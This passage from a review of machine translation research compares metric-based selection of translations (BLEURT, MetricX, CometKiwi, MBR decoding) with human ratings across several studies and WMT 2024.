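For English–German, 73 of the 96 errors that disappeared were in terminology or style. But mistranslations and omissions also became less common, and for German–English, mistranslations fell the most. BLEURT selection didn't trade accuracy for style in this study, so it doesn't show the hidden loss of accuracy that the explanation requires.

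The 2024 ratings also fit this explanation only partly. Selecting with MetricX reduced the penalty for other errors, such as those in style and terminology, from 0.43 to 0.30, so there was still room to improve the writing. Accuracy errors rose, which is a new finding, and a more fluent generator doesn't by itself explain why a metric would choose less accurate translations.

Single-metric selection had also failed with older and weaker generators. Freitag and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 93-million-parameter model and had professional translators rate the results from 0 to 6. Selecting with BLEURT raised the BLEURT score but lowered the translators' rating from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the same method had raised the rating from 4.47 to 4.67. Selecting with either of two QE metrics failed even with the larger model, giving ratings of 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the chosen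 translations had nothing to do with the source sentence.

Freitag and colleagues attribute that last result to the candidate pool. Unrestricted sampling produces some very bad candidates, and a QE metric may give one of them a high score. MBR decoding partly protects against this because a translation unrelated to the source usually differs from the other samples and so gets a low average score. A weak generator produces too many bad samples for this to work well. Kovacs and colleagues used epsilon sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, so their pools should have contained fewer bad candidates.

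A weak generator therefore seems to limit the benefit of selection by giving the metric many bad candidates to overrate, and a strong one by leaving less to gain. The two sets of results also differ in the metric, the text, the raters and the baseline, and Kovacs and colleagues' raters never scored translations selected with BLEURT. BLEURT correlates with their ratings about as well as MetricX does, so a large difference between the two metrics is unlikely but possible.

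### Later evidence

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, found large gains from selecting with one QE metric. They used CometKiwi22 to choose among 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. Four bilingual annotators then scored 50 English–Japanese segments for each model size, marking errors and giving an overall rating. The average ratings, where higher is better, were:

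| Model size (billion parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The human reference scored 73.5. The gain is much smaller for the larger models, which supports the part of Kovacs and colleagues' explanation about stronger generators. Tan and colleagues also conclude that small models with selection consistently beat larger ones without it. This holds against the next size up, but the 3-billion-parameter model with selection scores below an unselected sample from the 32-billion-parameter model. With 50 segments, differences of about a point mean little. Unselected samples from the 7-billion-parameter model even scored slightly lower than those from the 3-billion-parameter model.

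These gains don't contradict the 2024 results, because the baselines differ. Tan and colleagues compared selection with one random sample, and Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, which is usually a stronger baseline. Selecting by a metric can reliably avoid the worst samples and still produce a worse translation than greedy decoding. For a developer who could use greedy decoding instead, the 2024 comparison is more relevant.

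For English–Icelandic, selection made the translations worse in a way that neural metrics didn't detect. The Qwen models often mixed words from irrelevant languages, such as Chinese, into their Icelandic. As the pool grew, the neural scores rose steadily, while BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found the problem by reading the translations, not by collecting formal ratings. An ensemble of only those neural metrics would probably have chosen the same faulty text, so adding lexical metrics could help here.

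Tan and colleagues' study doesn't include an ensemble. The 2024 study is the only one discussed here in which people judged translations chosen by combined ranks, and it used a generator from 2023.

The yearly WMT competition also compares automatic scores with human judgement. In 2024, Tower-V2 led the automatic ranking but did less well in the human one, and Tan and colleagues name GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 as winners in many language pairs, including English–German and English–Chinese. The automatic ranking combined two metrics that Tower-V2 hadn't used for decoding, but this wasn't enough to reproduce the human order. One of the two, CometKiwi, belongs to the same family as COMET, which Tower-V2 did use, and may have overrated the same translations. The competition can't isolate this effect because its entries also differ in their models and training data.
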